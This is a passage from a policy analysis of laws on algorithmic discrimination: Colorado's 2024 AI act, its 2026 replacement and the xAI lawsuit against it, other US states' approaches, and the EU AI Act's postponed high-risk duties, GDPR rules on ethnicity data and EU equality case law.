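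The federal government added pressure in December 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order criticised Colorado's law and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered onerous. It also established an AI Litigation Task Force, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. A president cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration needed an act of Congress or a court ruling to block Colorado's law.

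### The xAI lawsuit and the Justice Department

xAI sued Weiser on 9 April 2026. It argued that the act was unconstitutionally vague because it did not adequately define "high-risk artificial intelligence system", "algorithmic discrimination" or "historical discrimination", and left the attorney general to decide what the rules meant. The first two terms do have long definitions in the act, but the third has none. The vagueness argument is probably stronger when applied to the duty of care. A company had to foresee which effects would be unlawful, and that depends on whether a court would accept its justification.

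Besides objecting that the act was vague, xAI argued that Colorado was regulating conduct in other states and endorsing discrimination. Its leading argument was that the act violated free speech by forcing the company to make Grok express Colorado's views on racial justice. That argument seems weak for a loan score, which contains no opinion on racial justice, but it is harder to dismiss for a chatbot that writes prose. xAI said the act covered Grok because customers could use it for tasks such as screening CVs and processing mortgage documents. The act stated that it imposed no obligation that harmed anyone's freedom of speech, but a court would have had to decide which obligations that excluded.

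The US Justice Department joined the case as a plaintiff on 24 April, with its own complaint. The judge allowed this the same day because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government a right to join equal-protection cases that its attorney general certifies as important. In a passage quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the department argued that companies would adjust their models by race to avoid liability, until "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". The administration makes essentially the same racial-balancing argument against disparate-impact law in general. But Colorado's act required reasonable care to prevent unlawful effects, and a lender could comply without equal outcomes.

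The department also objected to an exemption for discrimination intended to advance diversity, which it described in a press release as a "carveout for discriminatory algorithms" (Justice Department, 2026). The exemption was narrower than that suggests. It covered the use of AI for the sole purpose of "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool" to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. The car-loan company could probably have used AI to advertise in neighbourhoods where it had few customers. It is much less clear whether the company could also have approved more loans there because of the residents' race, which would still have been disparate treatment under federal law.

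Law and the Workplace's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) quotes a joint motion in the case, in which Weiser said he did not intend to enforce the act, or any replacement, until he had finished making rules. On 27 April the court granted a revised request for a pause. No judge has ruled on whether the act was constitutional.

The legislature introduced a replacement, passed it and sent it to Polis within five weeks of the lawsuit, and he signed it on 14 May. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that it had broad bipartisan support. The lawsuit may have hurried legislators, but it does not explain why they wanted a change, since Rodriguez, who sponsored both the original act and the replacement, had promised a revision two years earlier.

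### What the replacement keeps and drops

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers technology that processes personal data and has more than a trivial influence on decisions in most of the areas listed in the repealed law, but not legal services.

| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent discrimination | Reasonable care, for vendors and deployers | None |
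| Look for discrimination | Risk programme, yearly impact assessment, yearly check | None |
| Report it to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovery | None |
| Vendor's information for deployers | Data, limitations, tests for discrimination | Data, known limitations and risks, instructions, updates |
| Notice before a decision | Yes | Yes, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Main reasons and the AI's part | The decision and the software's part, within 30 days |
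| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes, but not of scores or opinions |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
| Records | Impact assessments, kept for three years after last use | Proof of compliance, kept for three years after each decision |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix a violation |

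The replacement law improves on the original in a few ways. Human reviewers must be trained, look at the underlying evidence, have authority to overturn the decision and not "default to the system output". This addresses a weakness of human review, since participants in the University of Washington's hiring experiment largely copied biased recommendations. Refused applicants can also ask for the name of the software and its vendor, which Derek Mobley would have found useful when he was trying to work out why employers had rejected him.

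The replacement also addresses the dispute over whether vendors or deployers are responsible. In a claim under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, a court can hold either liable and must divide the fault between them. A vendor is liable only if the deployer used its product as intended, but the vendor cannot use a contract to pass the cost of its own discrimination to the deployer. These provisions help people who already have evidence of discrimination, without making that evidence easier to find.

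Much of health care is no longer covered. A Colorado hospital using a score like the one that wrongly treated low spending as a sign of good health would have to give patients little more than a general notice that it uses advanced technology. A separate Colorado statute still prohibits insurers from using algorithms that unfairly discriminate.

### A start date without enforcement

The court's pause may delay enforcement of the replacement law well beyond 1 January. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) covers both the original law and any law that replaced it in the same legislative session. It protects companies from investigation or penalties for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a request from xAI for an injunction. xAI can make that request up to 28 days after Weiser adopts final rules. If he adopted them on 15 December,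 xAI would have until 12 January. If the court then ruled on 1 May, Weiser could never penalise a lender for violations that occurred before 16 May.

The docket listed no such request by mid-November, and the order does not specify what happens if xAI never files one. xAI may have less to challenge now, because the replacement contains neither the duty of care nor the diversity exemption. The repeal takes effect only on 1 January 2027, so the 2024 act's duties may technically have begun on 30 June 2026, but under the order Weiser cannot enforce them.

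Weiser published draft rules on 6 October and said he would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted, according to a US Chamber of Commerce letter, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). The Chamber wants at least twelve months between final rules and the first obligations. The legislature gave Weiser's department $46,190 for the first year, on the assumption that the law would need 0.4 of a full-time post. That might be enough to write rules and answer letters, but it seems unlikely to pay for investigations of software across the state. People who suffer discrimination can still sue under older laws, but they cannot sue a company merely for breaking this one.

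### Cost and vagueness against the duty to look

The best argument against the 2024 act is that it placed heavy demands on companies that buy software they cannot inspect. A property manager with 60 staff would not have qualified for the small-company exemption, and its vendor could have withheld trade secrets that would help explain the software's results. Compliance would also have cost small companies more relative to their business. If an outside assessor charged $15,000, a lender making 500 loans a year would pay $30 per loan, while one making 50,000 would pay 30 cents. Each violation could cost $20,000, according to xAI's complaint, so penalties for refusing 100 applicants could reach $2 million if each refusal counted as a separate violation.

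The act's scope was also hard to determine. It covered an AI output that "assists" in a decision and could change its outcome. A recruiter who asked a chatbot to summarise CVs might have needed an impact assessment, because an omission from the summary could keep someone from getting an interview. The replacement excludes most such summaries. The Chamber complains that Colorado has published no cost estimate even for the new rules.

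These problems were less severe than they sound because the act gave companies considerable protection. It presumed that a company had used reasonable care if it followed the act's procedures. A company also had a defence if it found and fixed a violation and followed a recognised risk framework. But a critic could argue that these protections would have encouraged companies to produce thorough paperwork without making fairer decisions.

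The argument for the act is that nobody else is well placed to find a disparity early. Suppose the car-loan company refuses 300 Black applicants under the replacement law. Each can get an accurate explanation, check their data for errors and have a trained person review the decision. Every reviewer might correctly conclude that the applicant's postcode has a high default rate. None of the 300 reviews would reveal that the lender approves Black applicants at 0.7 times the rate of white applicants, because that requires comparing the groups. Amsterdam found the bias in its welfare model by making such a comparison, and could then stop using the model.

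An impact assessment can miss discrimination, as accuracy tests of the hospital cost score did. The legislature could have made the original duty clearer and more useful by requiring a specific comparison of outcomes by group. It could also have lowered the cost by placing most of the testing on vendors, which could test a product once for many customers. Dropping the duty removed the vagueness but left refused applicants to discover discrimination themselves.

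### What other states have chosen

Colorado's new law resembles California's privacy rules on automated decisions, which also start to apply on 1 January 2027. California's rules apply only when software makes a significant decision without real human involvement, and they exempt many smaller companies (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Colorado's law also covers software that influences a human decision. It has no size exemption, so some small companies that would have been exempt from parts of the 2024 act must comply with all of the new one.

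Other states rely on their civil rights laws. Illinois's ban on employers' use of AI with discriminatory effects applies the disparate-impact test to automated decisions, as do California's employment rules, in force since October 2025. New Jersey's disparate-impact rules, adopted in December 2025, also cover housing and credit. In New Jersey, the car-loan company would have to justify using postcodes if someone challenged the gap. It would not have to do the yearly search that Colorado planned to require, but the risk of losing a case would give it a reason to.

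By contrast, Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact alone does not prove that intent. A Texas lender with the same model and the same gap in approvals would break the law only if someone could show that it chose the postcode data to exclude Black borrowers.

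## The European Union's AI Act and the postponed duties for high-risk systems

Colorado repealed its duty to look for discrimination, but the European Union has only postponed a similar one. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires vendors to examine certain AI systems for bias before selling them. This duty was due to begin on 2 August 2026, but in July an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved it to December 2027 for most systems that make or influence decisions about people. Until then, Europeans who think software has discriminated against them must rely on older laws on equality and data protection.

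### Which uses count as high-risk

Since February 2025, the Act has banned a few uses of AI, such as inferring people's race from their faces, with some exceptions for the police. Its duties to prevent bias mostly concern "high-risk" systems. These are either safety components in products such as lifts and medical devices, or systems for the uses listed in Annex III, which include sorting job applications, scoring borrowers, deciding who gets welfare benefits, searching for faces and assessing whether someone will offend. Annex III would probably have covered Amsterdam's Smart Check.

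A vendor can avoid the high-risk label if its tool performs only a narrow or preparatory task, such as sorting documents by type, and does not profile people. The vendor makes this judgement itself, but it must write down its reasons and register the tool in an EU database. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the original proposal for the amending law, would have dropped the registration requirement, but the final law kept a shorter version.

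### One CV-ranking tool under the Act

Suppose a vendor sells a CV-ranking program to a supermarket chain and a city government. The program profiles applicants, so it is high-risk.

The vendor must first check its data. *Article 10*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires it to address its design choices, the origin of its data and its assumptions about what the data measure. It must examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people the tool will rank. *Recital 67*, part of the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, extends these standards to labels. A vendor that trained its model on past hiring decisions would therefore have to justify using them as labels. The same check might have exposed the assumption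 in the US hospital score that spending measures illness.

Article 10 sets no maximum disparity and doesn't specify a measure of fairness. The vendor could compare selection rates, error rates or calibration, and these measures can conflict, as they did for COMPAS. *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026), a University of Vienna student paper, argues that the Act works like a product-safety law, treating bias as a technical fault to reduce and leaving existing equality law to decide whether the result is discrimination. The paper also finds a gap in how the Act deals with bias that emerges only in use. For example, the vendor's data might be sound, but the supermarket's recruiters might widen a small gap in scores by reading only the top ten CVs.

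The vendor must also design the program so that recruiters can understand its limits, guard against automation bias and override it. The program must keep automatic logs, and employers must store them for at least six months. Employers must also assign trained people with the authority to oversee the program, and tell applicants about its use. Derek Mobley received no such notice. A log of every score would settle one of the main disputes in his case against Workday, but six months could pass before an applicant suspects discrimination.

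The next step is the conformity assessment, which checks that the product meets all these requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, the vendor of a CV-ranking tool does this alone. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* requires the vendor to verify its own quality management system, examine its own technical documentation, and check that its design process and its plan for monitoring the product match that documentation. The vendor then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark, and registers the product.

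Face recognition gets a stricter check, with an outside assessor required unless the vendor has fully applied official European standards. When the buyer is a police or immigration authority, a public regulator acts as that assessor. The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring, credit and the other listed uses, but must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough assessors.

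The last safeguard before use is the fundamental rights impact assessment in the European Commission's *Article 27*. A city government must do one, but a supermarket chain that bought the same program need not. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that score borrowers or price life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of public services.

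The city must describe how it will use the tool and how often, which groups the tool may affect, what harm they may suffer, who will oversee the tool, and what the city will do if the harm occurs. It doesn't have to measure outcomes for applicants from different groups, so it could complete the form correctly without knowing that the tool rejects minority applicants at twice the usual rate.

| Step | Who does it | Who else can see it |
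|---|---|---|
| Check of data for bias | Vendor | Regulators, on request |
| Conformity assessment | Vendor | Regulators, on request |
| Registration | Vendor, and the city as a public body | The public |
| Rights impact assessment | City only | Regulator; the public gets a summary |
| Oversight and logs | Vendor and both employers | Regulators, on request |

Outside scrutiny therefore comes mostly after the product is on sale. National regulators can demand documents, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A vendor may also have to report discrimination it discovers, because the amended text counts a breach of fundamental-rights law as a "serious incident" if an AI system's malfunction leads to it (text marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

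Equality bodies, the public agencies that help victims of discrimination, can obtain documents created under the Act, but they can't obtain a comparison of outcomes by ethnicity if nobody has made one. Under the Omnibus, their requests go through the regulator that supervises AI products. This adds a step, but the regulator must get the documents from the vendor or employer if necessary.

### Ethnicity data: permission without a duty

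Testing the program for ethnic bias requires data on applicants' ethnicity. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, forbids organisations to process such data unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, but an applicant who wants a job may not feel free to refuse. Estimating ethnicity from names and addresses, as American investigators do, probably doesn't avoid the ban, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data that indirectly reveals a sensitive trait can also count as sensitive.

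The 2024 Act created an exception for vendors of high-risk systems. The Omnibus extends it to employers and others who use those systems, and to vendors and users of other AI. As the European Parliament and Council put it in the preamble, bias can also result from what a deployer does. They must show that using the data is strictly necessary, and meet these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
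- Technical measures limit re-use and protect the data, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives or can see the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

This exception already applies, so a vendor may test for ethnic bias more than a year before it must examine its data for bias. For everyone except vendors of high-risk systems, the Omnibus states that the exception creates no duty to test.

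Two of the conditions could make good testing harder. An organisation that deletes its data after correcting a bias, as required, would have to collect it again to notice a new one, such as the reversed bias that appeared when Amsterdam's model went from the laboratory into live use. The ban on sharing seems to stop the supermarket chain from sending ethnicity data to the vendor, which can change the model. It may also stop independent researchers from getting the data.

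Sharing data matters because small employers have too few applicants to detect small gaps. Suppose the program advances 20% of majority applicants and 16% of minority applicants, an impact ratio of 0.8. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual level of significance, the chain would need about 700 minority applicants in its data. If 5% of applicants belong to the minority and half of all applicants state their ethnicity, that would take about 28,000 applications. A vendor with many customers could reach that number quickly if it could pool their data.

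Many European organisations have no ethnicity data to begin with. French public bodies generally don't record it, and German ones usually record citizenship or migration background instead. The GDPR does not treat nationality as sensitive, so nationality is often the easiest substitute, but it can hide a disparity. Suppose 10,800 people apply for jobs in a country:

| | Applicants | Advanced | Rate |
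|---|---|---|---|
| Majority citizens | 9,000 | 2,700 | 30% |
| Minority citizens | 600 | 90 | 15% |
| Minority foreigners | 400 | 60 | 15% |
| Other foreigners | 800 | 240 | 30% |

The program advances minority applicants at half the rate of everyone else. But if the employer compares only citizens and foreigners, it finds rates of 29% and 25%, an impact ratio of 0.86. The gap looks smaller because both groups combine minority applicants with people whom the program advances twice as often.

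### Why minorities may not want to be counted

People whose families have suffered from official lists have good reasons to distrust this kind of testing. In the occupied Netherlands, the German authorities used population records that included religion to find Jews for deportation. In 2013 journalists revealed that police in southern Sweden had been keeping a register of more than 4,000 Roma, many of them children. In the childcare affair, the Dutch benefits office could single out foreigners by searching its ordinary records by nationality. A later government may break a promise to use data only against discrimination, and a leak could expose people even if the promise is kept.

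However, leaving ethnicity out of the records doesn't stop discrimination by proxy, and mainly prevents the people affected from proving it. Both errors harm them, which is a reason to let them help decide how the data are collected and who holds the data.

The danger would be smaller if the people who make decisions did not hold the data. When researchers tested the profile that the Dutch student-grant agency had used to choose home visits, the national statistics office supplied aggregate figures on students' migration background, so the agency did not need to hold each student's origin. This works best in countries whose statistics offices already have such records. Data on migration background also misses minorities who have lived in a country for generations, including many Roma.

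### Sixteen more months

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), nine days before the high-risk duties were due to begin. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

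The official reasons for the delay are that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would tell vendors how to comply, and that member states were late in setting up regulators and assessors. A vendor could reasonably want to know what "sufficiently representative" means before risking a fine of €15 million. But unfinished standards are a weaker reason to postpone every kind of testing. New York City's hiring law has other faults, but employers could follow its rule for calculating impact ratios without a European standard.

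The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) presents the changes as helping companies while keeping the law's main provisions in place. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that digital-rights groups think the EU's wider deregulation, which also affects the GDPR, goes too far, while industry finds it too slow. In November 2025, more than a hundred civil society groups warned that the wider package would roll back people's digital rights. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues instead that the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus postponed the duties without fixing this.

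The delay may last much longer than sixteen months for some products. The Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. The Omnibus makes clear that one sale is enough to exempt later copies of the same model. If the vendor sells its first copy in November 2027, the supermarket chain could buy an identical one in 2032, and neither company would owe applicants the new safeguards. The city government would have to comply by 2 August 2030, because public bodies have a final deadline. Vendors update most software often, so many will lose the exemption. But they now have a reason to avoid changes that might count as significant, including some that would reduce bias.

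The Omnibus formally postpones only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The rules on self-assessment and registration are in a later section whose start date did not change. But the definition of a high-risk system is among the postponed parts, so those rules probably don't bind anyone yet.

### Equality law and the shifted burden of proof

The EU has prohibited direct and indirect racial discrimination since its Race Equality Directive of 2000, whether a person or a program makes the decision. The directive covers work, education, social protection, healthcare, and goods and services, including housing. It excludes different treatment based on nationality, so someone challenging a citizenship indicator like the Dutch one would have to show that it disadvantaged people of a particular ethnic origin.

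The directive makes discrimination easier to prove in court. A claimant must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the other side must then prove that there was none. If an applicant shows that the CV program marks down a postcode where mostly minority families live, the supermarket chain might have to produce its results by group or justify the practice. An employer that never collected ethnicity data could struggle to produce those results.

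*CHEZ* (2015) suggests that such a claim is realistic. A Bulgarian electricity company put its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, but at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The Court of Justice held that a practice applied to a whole district could be ethnic discrimination, and that a shopkeeper there could bring a claim even though she was not Roma. The same reasoning could apply to a program that uses postcodes.

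The first step is much harder when the employer has all the information. In *Meister* (2012), a Russian-born engineer applied twice to a German company for a software developer job. The company rejected her without an interview and wouldn't tell her whether it had hired someone else. The court held that EU law gave her no right to know, although a national court could take the company's silence into account when deciding whether to presume discrimination.

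### Scores and explanations after SCHUFA

The GDPR gives people more direct rights over automated decisions. Article 22 generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. It allows exceptions, such as decisions necessary for a contract, but the person can then usually demand human review and contest the result. Companies could once avoid this article by having one firm calculate a score and another make the decision.

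The Court of Justice closed much of that gap in *SCHUFA* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the rule wouldn't have applied to the agency, and the lender couldn't have explained a score it didn't calculate. The same reasoning may cover the CV program if recruiters rarely look beyond its top candidates, but it would be harder to apply if they read every application and often disagreed with the ranking.

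In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she failed an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the company that ran the check had used her data to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she can see.

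That kind of explanation could expose a proxy. An applicant might learn that she would have ranked in the top ten with a different postcode, which might be enough to start an equality claim. She still wouldn't learn how the program ranked other people.

### Why there are few equality cases

Both of those claimants used data protection law, which did not require them to show that a company had treated one group worse than another. Equality law does require this, and European claimants, like rejected job applicants in the United States, lack the information they need to show it. *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination in Europe* (Xenidis, 2025), a report for the Council of Europe, finds that a lack of records on which systems public bodies use also hampers equality bodies, because they don't know where to direct their questions.

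Even campaigners who know about a system may get little access to it. In France, civil society groups requested the code of a model that the family benefits agency uses to select claimants for checks. Xenidis reports that the agency released only code for older versions and redacted lists of variables. Groups have since challenged the system before France's highest administrative court, alleging discrimination on grounds including sex, family status, age and disability. In Austria, researchers rather than a court showed that a prototype for the employment agency disadvantaged single mothers and jobseekers with a migration background.

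The few successful complaints tend to have unusually good evidence. In 2018 Finland's discrimination tribunal ruled against Svea Ekonomi, which had refused a man credit for building materials. The company scored him on his sex, age, home area and mother tongue, and he would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. Because the company used these traits directly, nobody had to infer discrimination from statistics.

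Robin Pocornie, a Black student in Amsterdam, had to rely on more general evidence. She said that the software monitoring her exams had trouble detecting her face. In December 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose rulings are not binding, found enough evidence to presume discrimination, partly because research had shown that face detection often works less well on darker skin. Her university then had to disprove discrimination, which made it produce data that she could not have obtained alone. In 2023 the institute accepted the university's evidence about the software and rejected her main claim, but criticised how the university had handled her complaint.

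Two EU directives from 2024 are meant to give equality bodies more resources and stronger powers, and member states had until June 2026 to put them into national law. A separate proposal would have helped people seeking compensation obtain evidence about high-risk AI, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.
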